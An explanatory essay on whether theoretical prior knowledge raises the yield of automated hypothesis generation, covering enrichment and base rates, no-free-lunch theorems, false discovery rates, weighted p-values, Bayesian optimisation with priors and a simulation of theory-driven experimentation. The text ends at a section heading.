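# Does Theoretical Prior Knowledge Raise the Yield of Automated Hypothesis Generation?

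## What prior knowledge and yield mean in automated search

Automated hypothesis generation uses computer programs to propose candidate answers to a scientific question, usually with an automatic way of checking them. The candidates can be molecular structures, equations, crystals, gene functions or code. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s, and some programs now run whole laboratories, where robots carry out the experiments the software chooses.

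Anyone who builds an automated hypothesis generator has to decide how much prior knowledge to give it. The program can search the possibilities exhaustively or at random (*brute-force search*), or it can use existing knowledge to choose which possibilities to generate and test first (*theory-guided search*). Guidance saves tests if the theory is good, but otherwise misdirects the search. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Automating the practice of science* that the quality of the prior knowledge limits how much guidance can help. The decision also matters for AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. This is because AI agents have begun to propose and run alignment experiments, where a false result can be hard to recognise.

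### The search loop

These programs share a cycle. In the version that Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automated Scientific Discovery*, a survey of the field, the system forms hypotheses to explain some observations, devises experiments to test them, runs the experiments, uses the results to revise how probable each hypothesis is, and starts again. The *generator* is the part that proposes hypotheses. The *test*, which may be an experiment, a calculation or an automatic scorer, accepts or rejects them, and the results guide the next proposal. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses the program can express, so the program can never propose one outside it.

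Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, a benchmark for programs that look for new materials, give the loop a precise form. Let $S$ be the space of candidate crystals and $O$ the "oracle", a function that returns the energy of any candidate. The program may call the oracle $B$ times; in their experiments $B$ was 50. At step $t$ a policy $\pi$ takes all the earlier candidates with their energies and picks the next one:

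$$s_t = \pi\big(\{(s_i, E_i)\}_{i<t}\big), \qquad E_t = O(s_t).$$

The program records the result and recalculates which materials count as stable. A material is stable, roughly, when no mixture of competing materials has a lower energy, so a crystal that looked stable at step 10 can lose that status when the program finds a better competitor at step 40. The goal is to have as many new stable materials as possible when the budget runs out.

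The policy often has several parts. A planner picks a chemical composition, a generator proposes crystal structures for it, a filter removes the invalid and redundant ones, and a selector ranks the rest. Prior knowledge can enter at any of these steps.

### Five forms of prior knowledge

*Prior knowledge* here means whatever people put into a search before its own results come in. That covers five rather different things:

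- *Hard constraints* remove hypotheses from the space altogether. Rules of chemical valence, which fix how many bonds an atom can form, kept impossible molecules out of DENDRAL, an early program for working out molecular structures, as Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues recount in *DENDRAL* (1993).
- *Rankings* keep every hypothesis in the space and change which ones come up first. An equation-finding program called ProGED, which Kramer and colleagues describe, draws formulas from a grammar whose rules carry probabilities, so some forms appear more often than others.
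- *The choice of representation* settles what a hypothesis looks like and how easily a search can move between hypotheses. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, rewrote one mathematical problem to cover a larger class of functions, and every search method they tried then found a better answer.
- *Predictors trained on past data* estimate the result of a test before anyone runs it. BacterAI, a system that studies bacterial metabolism, learned about one species faster when it started from a model of another, according to Musslick and colleagues.
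- *A direction set by a human* tells the search where to look. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which uses language models to write faster computer systems, targeted hints helped a search out of a dead end, while a run that kept its generic prompt made no further progress.

A wrong constraint puts the true hypothesis out of reach however long the search runs, while a wrong ranking only delays finding it. Human direction can have either effect, depending on how strictly the search follows it, and more direction is not always better. *Let the Barbarians In* describes hints as a trade-off, in which pruning the space makes the search faster but narrower. The starting program poses the same problem. On one task, a very simple starting program left the search stuck, but on another, a simple greedy program led to better results than a stronger existing policy, because the stronger policy confined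 the search to programs similar to itself.

Every search uses some knowledge, since someone had to define the space. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, used the term Well-Formedness Threshold for the minimum knowledge needed even to formulate a task. This requirement applies even to the most automated systems now running. Musslick and colleagues observe that fully closed-loop laboratories still work within a range of experiments and models that human researchers defined. "Brute force" can therefore only mean a search that uses no knowledge of the subject *beyond* what defines the space.

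Even that modest definition is hard to meet with language models. One of the baselines that Gideoni and colleagues tested is random sampling, which asks a model for many programs and keeps the best. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generates each program without using earlier results, but the search still starts with prior knowledge because the model learned a great deal of mathematics and programming in training.

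### Counting what a search finds

The *base rate* is the share of true hypotheses among those tested. The *hit rate* is the share that pass the test, whether or not they are true. The two differ because tests make mistakes. A *false positive* is a false hypothesis that passes, and the *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass. It depends heavily on the base rate. *Enrichment* is the base rate among the selected hypotheses divided by the base rate in the whole space. *Yield*, the quantity that matters most here, is the number of true and useful hypotheses found per test or per unit of cost.

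Suppose a library holds 10,000 compounds, 100 of which have some useful effect, and the test never errs. The base rate is 1%. A chemist uses theory to pick a shortlist of 200 compounds, and 40 of them work. The guided search has a hit rate of 20%, which is 20 times the base rate, so its enrichment is 20. Brute force, which tests the library in random order, has an expected hit rate of 1%.

| Budget, in tests | Hits from the shortlist | Expected hits from brute force |
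|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 100 |

With a budget of 200 tests, a search guided by the theory finds far more useful compounds than one without it. With more than 4,000 tests it finds fewer, although its hit rate is still twenty times higher, because its shortlist ran out long before and omitted 60 useful compounds. The budgets in the lower rows of the table are impractical if each test takes a week of laboratory work, but easy to reach if each takes a millisecond of computing.

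The program missed 60 compounds because the chemist used the theory as a constraint. Had the chemist used it to rank compounds instead, the program would have found the same 40 in the first 200 tests and then gone on to the other 60. Cost can also cancel the theory's advantage. If choosing a compound by theory makes each test twenty times as expensive, an enrichment of 20 yields no more finds per unit of money than testing without the theory.

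*Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (Borg, Muckley and colleagues, 2022) shows the same gap between hits per test and the share of all targets found. It describes a simulated search through about 1,900 compounds for the 193 in the top tenth by band gap, an electronic property. The program trained a model on 50 compounds from outside the target range, tested the most promising candidate, retrained and repeated. After 20 rounds it had found about 7% of the targets, or roughly 13 in 20 tests, where random picks would find about two. The paper calls the 7% figure "discovery yield", which differs from yield as defined above because it is a share of all the targets.

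Enrichment can never exceed one divided by the base rate, so an enrichment figure means little unless the base rate is also given. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) tested machine-learned predictors in *Matbench Discovery* as fast filters ahead of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Their test set contains about 33,000 stable crystals among 215,000, so a perfect filter could reach an enrichment of only about 6.5. The best filters reached about 6 on their first 10,000 picks, which is nearly as good as possible. In the library of compounds above, where the ceiling is 100, an enrichment of 6 would be mediocre.

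Riebesell and colleagues call this ratio the "discovery acceleration factor". Borg and colleagues use the same name for a measure of speed. If random search needs ten tests to find its first target and a guided strategy needs five, the factor is 2. Malik and colleagues also report this measure, along with an "enhancement factor", the ratio of discoveries after the same number of tests. A factor below 1 means that guidance made the search worse. This happened for most target ranges when Borg and colleagues tried always testing the compound with the most uncertain prediction. That strategy chose tests to improve the model, so it tested hardly any likely targets.

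A high hit rate can also consist largely of false or trivial hits. Riebesell and colleagues point out that a predictor with a small average error may still produce many false positives when its predictions lie close to the line between stable and unstable, where a small error changes the classification. A *degenerate hypothesis* satisfies the search's own criterion but is trivial, a near-duplicate of an earlier find, or an exploit of the scorer. A crystal search, for example, could raise its count by taking a known stable crystal, shifting its atoms slightly and submitting it again. The result might well be stable, so a more accurate energy calculation would not catch it. Malik and colleagues therefore compare each proposal with the known materials and all earlier proposals, and give no credit for a close match.

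### Two opposed claims about knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum made the best-known case for building knowledge into a system. Their *knowledge principle* is that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They stress the word *specific* because, in their view, general methods alone do not constrain a search enough. When DENDRAL began, according to Lindsay and colleagues, the prevailing view attributed intelligence to reasoning power. Under the knowledge principle, by contrast, a simple inference method suffices if the program has enough knowledge of its subject.

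Lenat and Feigenbaum claim that, up to the level of a competent practitioner, each added piece of knowledge helps more than the last. For many practical tasks, 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough to reach that level. Beyond it, knowledge and search are about equally useful, and the extra rules mostly handle rare cases. Because an expert program performs well within the limits of its knowledge but fails abruptly beyond them, they added a second hypothesis, that coping with unexpected situations requires broad general knowledge and analogies to distant fields.

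In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research: general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. Twenty years later the same happened in Go, where programs combined search with learning from self-play. Statistical methods also replaced hand-built knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build in what they know, see an immediate improvement, and then plateau, until a method that scales overtakes theirs. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers plan as though their computing power were fixed, but it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a typical project.

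The two sides agree on some of the facts. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge *always* helps in the short term, and Lenat and Feigenbaum grant that computation can substitute for knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that to speed up a blind search 43 million times, one could perhaps use a machine with 43 million processors by 1995, or one could have asked the chemists in 1965. They favor asking the chemists, while Sutton in effect advises relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson*.

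The right advice for automated discovery depends partly on which resource is scarce. A chess program can test a move by playing on, which takes only computation, so cheaper computers allow more tests. If a program needs a five-day yeast culture for each test, cheaper computers let it spend more computation on choosing which culture to grow, but they don't increase the number of cultures it can grow. In all of Sutton's historical cases, tests took only computation, so the cases provide little evidence about yield per test when tests are slow and physical.

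The answer also depends on what counts as knowledge. Sutton argues against knowledge that people write in by hand. A predictor trained on a large body of past data counts as prior knowledge under the definition used here, but it comes from learning, one of the two methods he recommends. Evidence that trained predictors raise yield therefore supports theory-guided search in the broad sense without refuting *The Bitter Lesson*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Sutton and makes a related distinction. It argues that the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less and less about proteins, but that the system will still gain from concentrating on them.

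### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether prior knowledge raises yield, an experimenter has to vary the knowledge while keeping the budget, the test, and the hypothesis space the same. The knowledge supplied must also contain no hidden answers.

Gideoni and colleagues studied code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scorer measures the results. One task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The standard prompt for ShinkaEvolve, a code-evolution system, gives the best known total and expert suggestions, such as mixing circle sizes and placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its best previously reported result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt and everything else unchanged. A rival system tested with the minimal prompt would have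 looked worse for reasons unrelated to its search method. Six runs are too few to say how much the extra information helped, because a split this favourable to the standard prompt would still occur one time in five if the information made no difference.

The choice of hypothesis space can matter more than the choice of search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower numbers are better, all the methods improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all of them reached 0.3482 for the same $20, a further gain about twenty times as large. Someone comparing one method on the new formulation with another on the old one would have wrongly attributed the difference to the methods.

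Whether two methods have an equal budget depends on what is counted. Each method in that study had $20 of language-model calls per mathematical problem, but the simple sampling methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Malik and colleagues count only calls to the oracle, reasonably arguing that in practice the experiment or high-quality simulation takes far more resources than deciding what to try. Neither budget includes the hours experts spend developing a good hint or formulation. Sutton objects to building in knowledge because those hours are not spent on scaling computation.

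Even when every method faces the same test, the test can favor methods whose guidance resembles it. In the *MADE* experiments, a pipeline with a trained generator and a machine-learned energy model as its selector found materials 6.4 times as fast as random search. The benchmark's fast oracle is also a machine-learned energy model, so part of that gain may come from agreement between two similar models, and a laboratory might not reproduce that part.

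The hardest condition to check is that the knowledge does not already contain the answers. Sometimes a rule can ensure this. Riebesell and colleagues give predictors only the rough starting structure of each crystal, because computing the settled structure requires the calculation that the predictor is supposed to avoid. Malik and colleagues ask that trained components learn only from the materials the search is allowed to know at the start. Such a rule is hard to enforce for language models. Kramer and colleagues note that the standard equation-discovery benchmarks were part of the models' training data, so a model that produces one of those equations may be recalling it rather than discovering it. One remedy is to use problems whose answers were published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The Gemini models in the circle-packing study had a cutoff of January 2025, several months before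 Google DeepMind published the reference bounds found by AlphaEvolve, its code-evolution system.

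## When a prior should help, according to probability theory

We can answer part of the question without experiments. Probability theory gives conditions under which prior knowledge raises yield, and limits on the harm a wrong prior can do.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The most general results come from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every candidate a score. A search method is a rule that takes the scores found so far and returns a candidate it has not yet tested. Repeated tests of the same candidate don't count, and neither does computing time. Let $v$ be the list of scores that a method has collected after $m$ tests. Then for any two methods $A_1$ and $A_2$,

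$$\sum_f P(v \mid f, m, A_1) = \sum_f P(v \mid f, m, A_2).$$

When performance is averaged over every possible function with equal weight, all search methods do equally well by any measure that depends only on the scores they find.

Suppose three hypotheses, A, B and C, are each either true or false, and the eight possible worlds are equally likely. If a program tests A and finds that it is true, four worlds remain. B is true in two of them, and C is true in two. The result for A therefore gives no information about B or C, and no rule for choosing between them can do better than any other.

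Wolpert and Macready add that the theorem still holds if the average covers only rearrangements of one fixed set of scores. In the previous section's library of 10,000 compounds, 100 work. Averaged over all the ways of distributing those 100 among the 10,000, the first 200 tests find two working compounds, whatever the order of testing. The chemist whose shortlist of 200 contained 40 working compounds did better because the real library was one of the rare arrangements that fit the theory.

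None of this makes guidance useless, since nobody has to search all possible libraries. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the uniform average is a mathematical tool and that the theorems don't recommend it as a belief about the world. Real problems arise with some probability $P(f)$, and the chance that method $A$ reaches performance $\phi$ is

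$$P(\phi \mid m, A) = \sum_f P(\phi \mid f, m, A)\,P(f).$$

The first factor depends only on the method, and the second only on the world. A method performs well when it has high values on the functions that are likely to occur, so any advantage over random search must come from this match between the method and the world.

Wolpert and Macready insist that a researcher has to know *which* structure the world has and build that knowledge into the method. Knowing only that the world has some structure justifies no particular search method. They support this point by proving a version of the theorem that averages over all distributions $P(f)$. A program that moves toward better scores, for example, relies on the assumption that good candidates lie near other good ones. Across all possible functions, it loses to a program that moves toward worse scores as often as it wins.

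Predictors trained on past data also rest on an assumption. Researchers usually choose among learning methods by cross-validation, keeping the method that best predicts data left out of its training. Wolpert shows that keeping the method that predicts those data *worst* would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. Hardly anyone doubts that cross-validation works better in practice, but its advantage depends on which problems actually occur, and the mathematics doesn't determine that.

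Random search needs no such assumption. If the test never errs, the expected hit rate of random search equals the base rate however the library is arranged. A fixed shortlist matches the base rate only on average across arrangements, and can do far better or far worse in any one of them. Random search is therefore a good standard of comparison, and a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea whether the available theory is right.

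Methods perform exactly equally on average only under narrow conditions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that this equality doesn't hold for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the necessary and sufficient conditions for equality under general distributions of problems and finds that real problems can't be expected to meet them. Some methods are therefore better than others on average in realistic settings. But these results don't identify the better method for a given subject, so a theory still has to fit the problem to be useful.

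### How the base rate changes the meaning of a positive result

So far we have assumed a perfect test. If the test is imperfect, guidance also changes how many of the accepted hypotheses are true.

Let $b$ be the base rate, $P$ the power of the test (the probability that a true hypothesis passes) and $a$ its false-positive rate (the probability that a false one passes). Out of $n$ tested hypotheses, $nb$ are true, and $nbP$ of those pass on average. The other $n(1-b)$ are false, and $na(1-b)$ of those pass. The share of accepted hypotheses that are true is therefore

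$$\frac{bP}{bP + a(1-b)}.$$

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this formula famous, in terms of the odds $R = b/(1-b)$. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a simpler form, in which the odds after a positive test are the odds before it multiplied by $P/a$. With the conventional values $P = 0.8$ and $a = 0.05$, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16, so an accepted hypothesis is more likely true than false only if the base rate was above 1 in 17, or about 6%.

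Suppose a space holds 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A brute-force search tests all of them. A good theory narrows the search to 1,000 hypotheses that include 50 true ones, an enrichment of 5, whereas a wrong theory narrows it to 1,000 that include only 5 true ones, an enrichment of 0.5.

| Search | Tests | True hypotheses tested | True positives | False positives | Share of accepted that are true | Hit rate |
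|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 5.8% |
| Good theory | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | about 48 | 46% | 8.8% |
| Wrong theory | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | about 50 | 7% | 5.4% |

Testing with the good theory yields 40 true hypotheses per thousand tests, compared with 8 for brute force and 4 for the wrong theory. The good theory also makes a positive result more than three times as likely to be true. But like the chemist's shortlist, it leaves out many true hypotheses (50 here), and brute force finds twice as many in total.

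The hit rates are very similar because false positives make up most of the hits in every row and occur at nearly the same rate whatever the theory. A team that followed the wrong theory would see about 54 hits in 1,000 tests, compared with about 58 from random picks. Such a count typically varies by about seven through chance, so the team could not tell from its hit rate that the theory was making things worse.

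Repeating the test helps a great deal when tests take few resources. If brute force retests its 575 accepted hypotheses, and the errors of the second test are independent of the first, about 64 true and 25 false ones survive. About 72% of the survivors are then true, and brute force has found more true hypotheses than the good theory, using 10,575 tests in all. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, recommend replication for this reason. They cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently. Replication helps much less if the test itself is flawed, because the same false hypotheses will pass again.

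Ioannidis models such flaws with a bias term $u$, the share of otherwise negative results that researchers report as positive. In his example, a study with 60% power tests 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. A positive result raises the probability that a variant affects the risk from 0.01% to only 0.12%. A bias of 10% reduces that to 0.044%.

Bias matters here because guidance can cause it. Ioannidis lists commitment to a theory among the reasons why scientists report false findings. If belief in the good theory above led its supporters to report 24% of their would-be negative results as positive, the share of true findings would fall from 46% to 14%, the same as for unbiased brute force. The theory would still be a good guide to what to test. Its supporters would just have become poor judges of the results. (A search that keeps only the best of many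 noisy scores has a related problem.)

Critics have disputed how far Ioannidis's model supports his claim that most published research findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that the probability of a hypothesis depends on much more than the test result, but argue that his model severely understates the evidence that studies can provide, which makes the conclusion partly circular. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that the model treats every hypothesis as simply true or false, whereas the usefulness of a drug or material comes in degrees. These objections matter less for comparing searches than for Ioannidis's headline claim, because the comparison applies the same test to groups of hypotheses with different base rates.

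### When guidance pays for itself

The point at which the cost of guidance cancels its advantage has a simple formula. Let $t$ be the cost of one test, $s$ the cost of applying the knowledge per tested hypothesis, and $e$ the enrichment. Brute force finds $bP$ true hypotheses per test and pays $t$. Guided search finds $ebP$ and pays $t + s$. Guidance gives more true finds per unit of cost when

$$\frac{ebP}{t+s} > \frac{bP}{t}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad e > 1 + \frac{s}{t}.$$

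The base rate and the power cancel out. What matters is how expensive the knowledge is compared with the test.

If a laboratory test costs \$1,000 and choosing a compound by theory costs \$100, an enrichment of 1.1 is enough to break even, so almost any theory better than chance is worth using. If the test is a calculation that costs a tenth of a cent, and using a language model to propose each candidate costs ten cents, the enrichment has to exceed 101. A base rate of 1% caps enrichment at 100, so testing candidates without a theory would then cost less per hit than using even a perfect one. A theory with an enrichment below 1 raises the cost per hit even if applying it is free.

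If a program scores all 10,000 hypotheses to select 1,000, $s$ is ten times the cost of one score. If someone first has to develop the theory or train the predictor, $s$ also includes that one-time cost divided by the number of tests it will guide. A large search can therefore justify an investment that a small one can't, provided the enrichment lasts. In the example above, it doesn't last long. After the good theory's 1,000 picks, only 50 of the remaining 9,000 hypotheses are true, a base rate of 0.56%.

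The rule also assumes that a false positive costs nothing beyond its test. Often somebody has to follow up every hit. Suppose each follow-up costs $c$, and let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hit rates of brute force and guided search. The condition becomes

$$e > \frac{t + s + c\,h_1}{t + c\,h_0}.$$

If each hit in the cheap calculation needs a \$100 follow-up, the threshold drops from 101 to about 1.5, given the ten-cent language model and the table's hit rates for brute force and the good theory. The good theory has an enrichment of 5, so it is clearly worth using. Cheap computation therefore favors brute force only if checking the hits is also cheap.

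### Weighted p-values

Using the wrong theory as a constraint excluded 95 true hypotheses. Some ways of using a prior limit this harm. One of them suits large screens, where researchers test every hypothesis anyway and the hard part is deciding which to accept.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Accepting every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05 produced 495 false positives in the brute-force search. The classical remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests $m$. For 10,000 tests, the threshold falls to 0.000005, and the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. But many real effects of moderate size no longer pass.

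Weighting keeps the same total allowance for error and distributes it unevenly. Before seeing any results, the researcher gives each hypothesis a weight $w_i \ge 0$, with larger weights for the more plausible ones, such that the weights average 1. Hypothesis $i$ passes if

$$p_i \le \frac{w_i\,\alpha}{m},$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall error level, here 0.05. Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof that this is safe. A false hypothesis passes with probability at most $w_i\alpha/m$. The weights sum to $m$, so these probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$, however foolish the weights are.

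Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, proved a similar result for the false discovery rate. The usual procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ hypotheses. The weighted version first divides each p-value by its weight, and still keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$. A bad prior can therefore make the procedure miss true hypotheses, but it can't raise the expected share of false ones among those accepted above $\alpha$.

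Few true finds are usually lost. For example, suppose the two theories from the table supply weights instead of a shortlist, and each theory's 1,000 favorites get ten times the weight of the rest. The weights are then about 5.3 and 0.53. If each of the 100 true hypotheses would have a 50% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold without weights, and the test statistics are normally distributed, a favored true hypothesis has about a 65% chance of passing and any other true hypothesis about 45%.

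| Weights | True hypotheses among the favorites | Expected true finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| From the good theory | 50 | about 55 |
| From the wrong theory | 5 | about 46 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | about 45 |

A favored hypothesis gains 15 percentage points while a neglected one loses only 5, because far out in the tail of a normal distribution, nearly halving the threshold raises the required signal strength by only about 3%. Since few hypotheses are favored, a small reduction in the weight of each of the others allows a large increase in theirs. In this example, weighting helps only if the favored tenth contains more than about 27 of the 100 true hypotheses, so a theory only slightly better than chance would do a little harm.

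*Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) tried the method on a synthetic genome with 100,000 tests and 20 real signals, all weak. The weights came from a simulated linkage study, an older kind of genetic study that points to broad regions of the genome. Without weights, the Bonferroni correction found 2 of the 20 signals, and with tenfold weights on 5% of the tests, it found 5. With other settings it found between 2 and 6, with no false discoveries.

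They also describe a real study of nicotine dependence. It tested 3,713 variants in 348 genes and gave tenfold weight to variants in 52 receptor genes. Of the 39 variants it identified, 78% lay in nicotine receptor genes, which accounted for only 15% of the variants tested. The weights made it easier for those variants to pass, which weakens this result as evidence for the prior. The study also accepted a false discovery rate of 40%, so as many as 16 of the 39 could be false on average.

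The guarantee depends on how the researcher chooses the weights. Genovese and colleagues found in simulations that even completely wrong weights did not seriously reduce power, but they add that the weights must not be too large. A weight of zero is equivalent to a hard constraint, because that hypothesis can never pass. The researcher also has to fix the weights without looking at the p-values. Roeder and Wasserman warn that trying several weightings and keeping the one with the most discoveries can inflate the error rate, although the effect was small in their simulations.

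### Bayesian optimisation with a fading prior

Bayesian optimisation, which some laboratories use to choose experiments, applies knowledge when deciding what to test next. This is earlier than p-value weighting, which does not reduce the number of tests. Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each test is expensive and returns a score, and the aim is to find the candidate with the best score. After every test, the program fits a statistical model that predicts each untested candidate's score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An *acquisition function* combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a single number. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best result so far, counting zero if it fails to. The program then tests the candidate with the highest value.

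Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, let an expert add a prior $\pi(x)$, the probability that the best candidate lies at $x$. If $A_n(x)$ is the acquisition function at step $n$, the program now maximises

$$A_n(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ expresses confidence in the expert. The exponent shrinks as results come in, so the prior dominates at first and then fades. Hvarfner and colleagues set $\beta$ to a tenth of the total number of tests. With 50 tests, $\beta$ is 5. Consider a candidate that the expert rates 100 times less likely than the favorite. At step 1 its relative score is divided by ten billion, at step 5 by 100, at step 10 by 10, and at step 50 by only 1.6.

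Their main theorem compares this with ordinary expected improvement. Define the loss as the expected gap between the best result found and the true optimum, in the worst case over a class of suitably smooth functions. The loss with the prior is at most

$$\left(\frac{\max \pi}{\min \pi}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

times the bound for the ordinary method. This factor approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so in the long run even a badly wrong prior does no harm. The prior has to be positive everywhere, which rules out hard constraints.

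The theorem guarantees little in the short run, and Hvarfner and colleagues acknowledge that a strong prior carries no guarantee there. If the largest and smallest values of $\pi$ differ by a factor of 100, the bound after 50 tests is 1.6 times the ordinary one. If they differ by a factor of $10^{20}$, as they might in a narrow prior from a very confident expert, the bound is still 100 times the ordinary one. Hvarfner and colleagues also note that people who tune deep-learning systems typically run fewer than 50 full trainings, so the guarantee is weakest for the users who most need a prior.

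The experiments are more encouraging. Hvarfner and colleagues built strong, weak and deliberately wrong priors for three test problems with two to eight dimensions. With the strong and weak priors, the method stayed up to ten times closer to the optimum than a standard program that only started from the expert's best guess. With the wrong prior, it recovered to about the same result as the standard program within 100 steps. On an image-classification task, it did better after 4 tests than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50, a 12.5-fold speed-up. The prior for that task came from published default settings, which had been found by earlier tuning. Anyone who already has those defaults benefits from the speed-up, but the figure doesn't count the tests used to find them.

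Recovery from a wrong prior also depends on the statistical model. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the method deceptive priors that pointed to poor regions. Over 500 tests it recovered when the model was a Gaussian process, which the theory assumes, but not when the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They therefore added a safeguard. Before accepting a prior, the program compares the region the expert recommends with the region around the best result so far, and rejects the prior if the model rates the recommended region as much worse. The safeguard helped on nearly all tasks. On one, it often failed to detect deceptive priors, and on two others it rejected useful priors at first, when the model had too little data to assess them reliably.

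Other methods let the evidence correct the prior more directly. In *Evidence-Gated LLM Priors for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026), language models predict molecular properties, and the statistical model learns only the difference between those predictions and the measured values. *DisCoMBO* (2026) combines a detector for misleading priors with a fallback, and in its tests the search recovered over time even when it accepted every misleading prior.

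It is also possible to limit the prior's influence from the start instead of letting it fade. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, have a language model translate an expert's written beliefs, or its own, into a function $\pi(x)$ between 0 and 1. They then multiply the acquisition function by

$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\pi(x), \qquad \lambda \le 0.9,$$

where $\lambda$ is the degree of trust. The multiplier never falls below 0.1, so a candidate with a high enough acquisition value can always overcome the expert's doubts. For expected improvement without measurement noise, a wrong prior worsens the bound on the loss by at most a factor of 10, at any stage of the search. If the prior gives the true optimum its full value of 1, the bound does not worsen at all, however wrong the prior is elsewhere.

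Which guarantee is better depends on the prior and the budget. With $\beta = 5$ and prior values that differ by a factor of 100, the penalty factor for the fading prior drops below 10 after ten tests and keeps falling. If the prior values differ by a factor of $10^{20}$, reaching that level takes 100 tests. Even a penalty factor of 10 is large. In a problem with six dimensions, the worst-case bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, so offsetting that penalty could take a million times as many tests. Typical problems are much easier than the worst case. Giroux and colleagues, for example, report better outcomes in nerve stimulation and solar-plant design with budgets of only 12 to 20 tests.

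## Simulated scientists who choose experiments by theory or at random

Whether a prior helps depends on how well it fits the world, which researchers can't fully check because they don't know the whole truth. The programmer of a simulation does know it and can measure how far each simulated scientist's theory is from it, but the results hold only for the kind of world the programmer built.

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman compared seven ways of choosing experiments. Random choice led to the most accurate theories. Agents that tried to confirm a theory, falsify it, or settle a disagreement between two theories ended up with less accurate theories, though these looked better to the agents who held them. The preprint dates from 2022, and *Collective Intelligence* published the study in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's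 *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). The details below come from the preprint.

### How the simulation works

The simulated world, or ground truth, is a probability distribution over things with 20 or 100 measurable properties. It has 2, 10 or 30 clusters, each a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions, where some properties can vary together). The preprint's example is an alien species whose height, weight, brain size and memory are related in some ways and independent in others.

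To run an experiment, an agent picks one property and sets its value. The simulation then draws the other values from the ground truth, given the chosen value. The agent's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each observation of 20 or 100 properties into 3 or 6 numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. With so few numbers, a theory can succeed only by capturing regularities. Groups of 5 or 10 agents exchange data or theories in various ways until the group has made 300 observations.

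Dubova and colleagues measured each theory's reconstruction error twice, once on the data the agents had collected, which was all the agents had access to, and once on 10,000 fresh samples from the ground truth. The table gives the average errors relative to random choice, estimated from 9,060 simulations. These values are in units of squared error, so they rank the strategies but don't give the percentage differences between them.

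| Strategy | Where the agent experiments next | Error on collected data | Error on the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At a random value of a random property | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | Far from all its earlier observations | +158 | +262 |
| Disagreement and falsification | Near a badly explained observation that divides two agents' theories | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | Near an observation that its theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
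| Disagreement | Near an observation that divides two agents' theories | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | Near a well-explained observation that divides two agents' theories | −431 | +720 |
| Confirmation | Near an observation that its theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |

All five strategies that used a theory did better than random choice on the collected data but worse on the ground truth. This held for simple and complex worlds, small and large groups, and every way of sharing results. The theory-driven agents did worse on the ground truth even though each began with ten random experiments and afterwards chose about one in ten at random.

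### Why the theories looked better than they were

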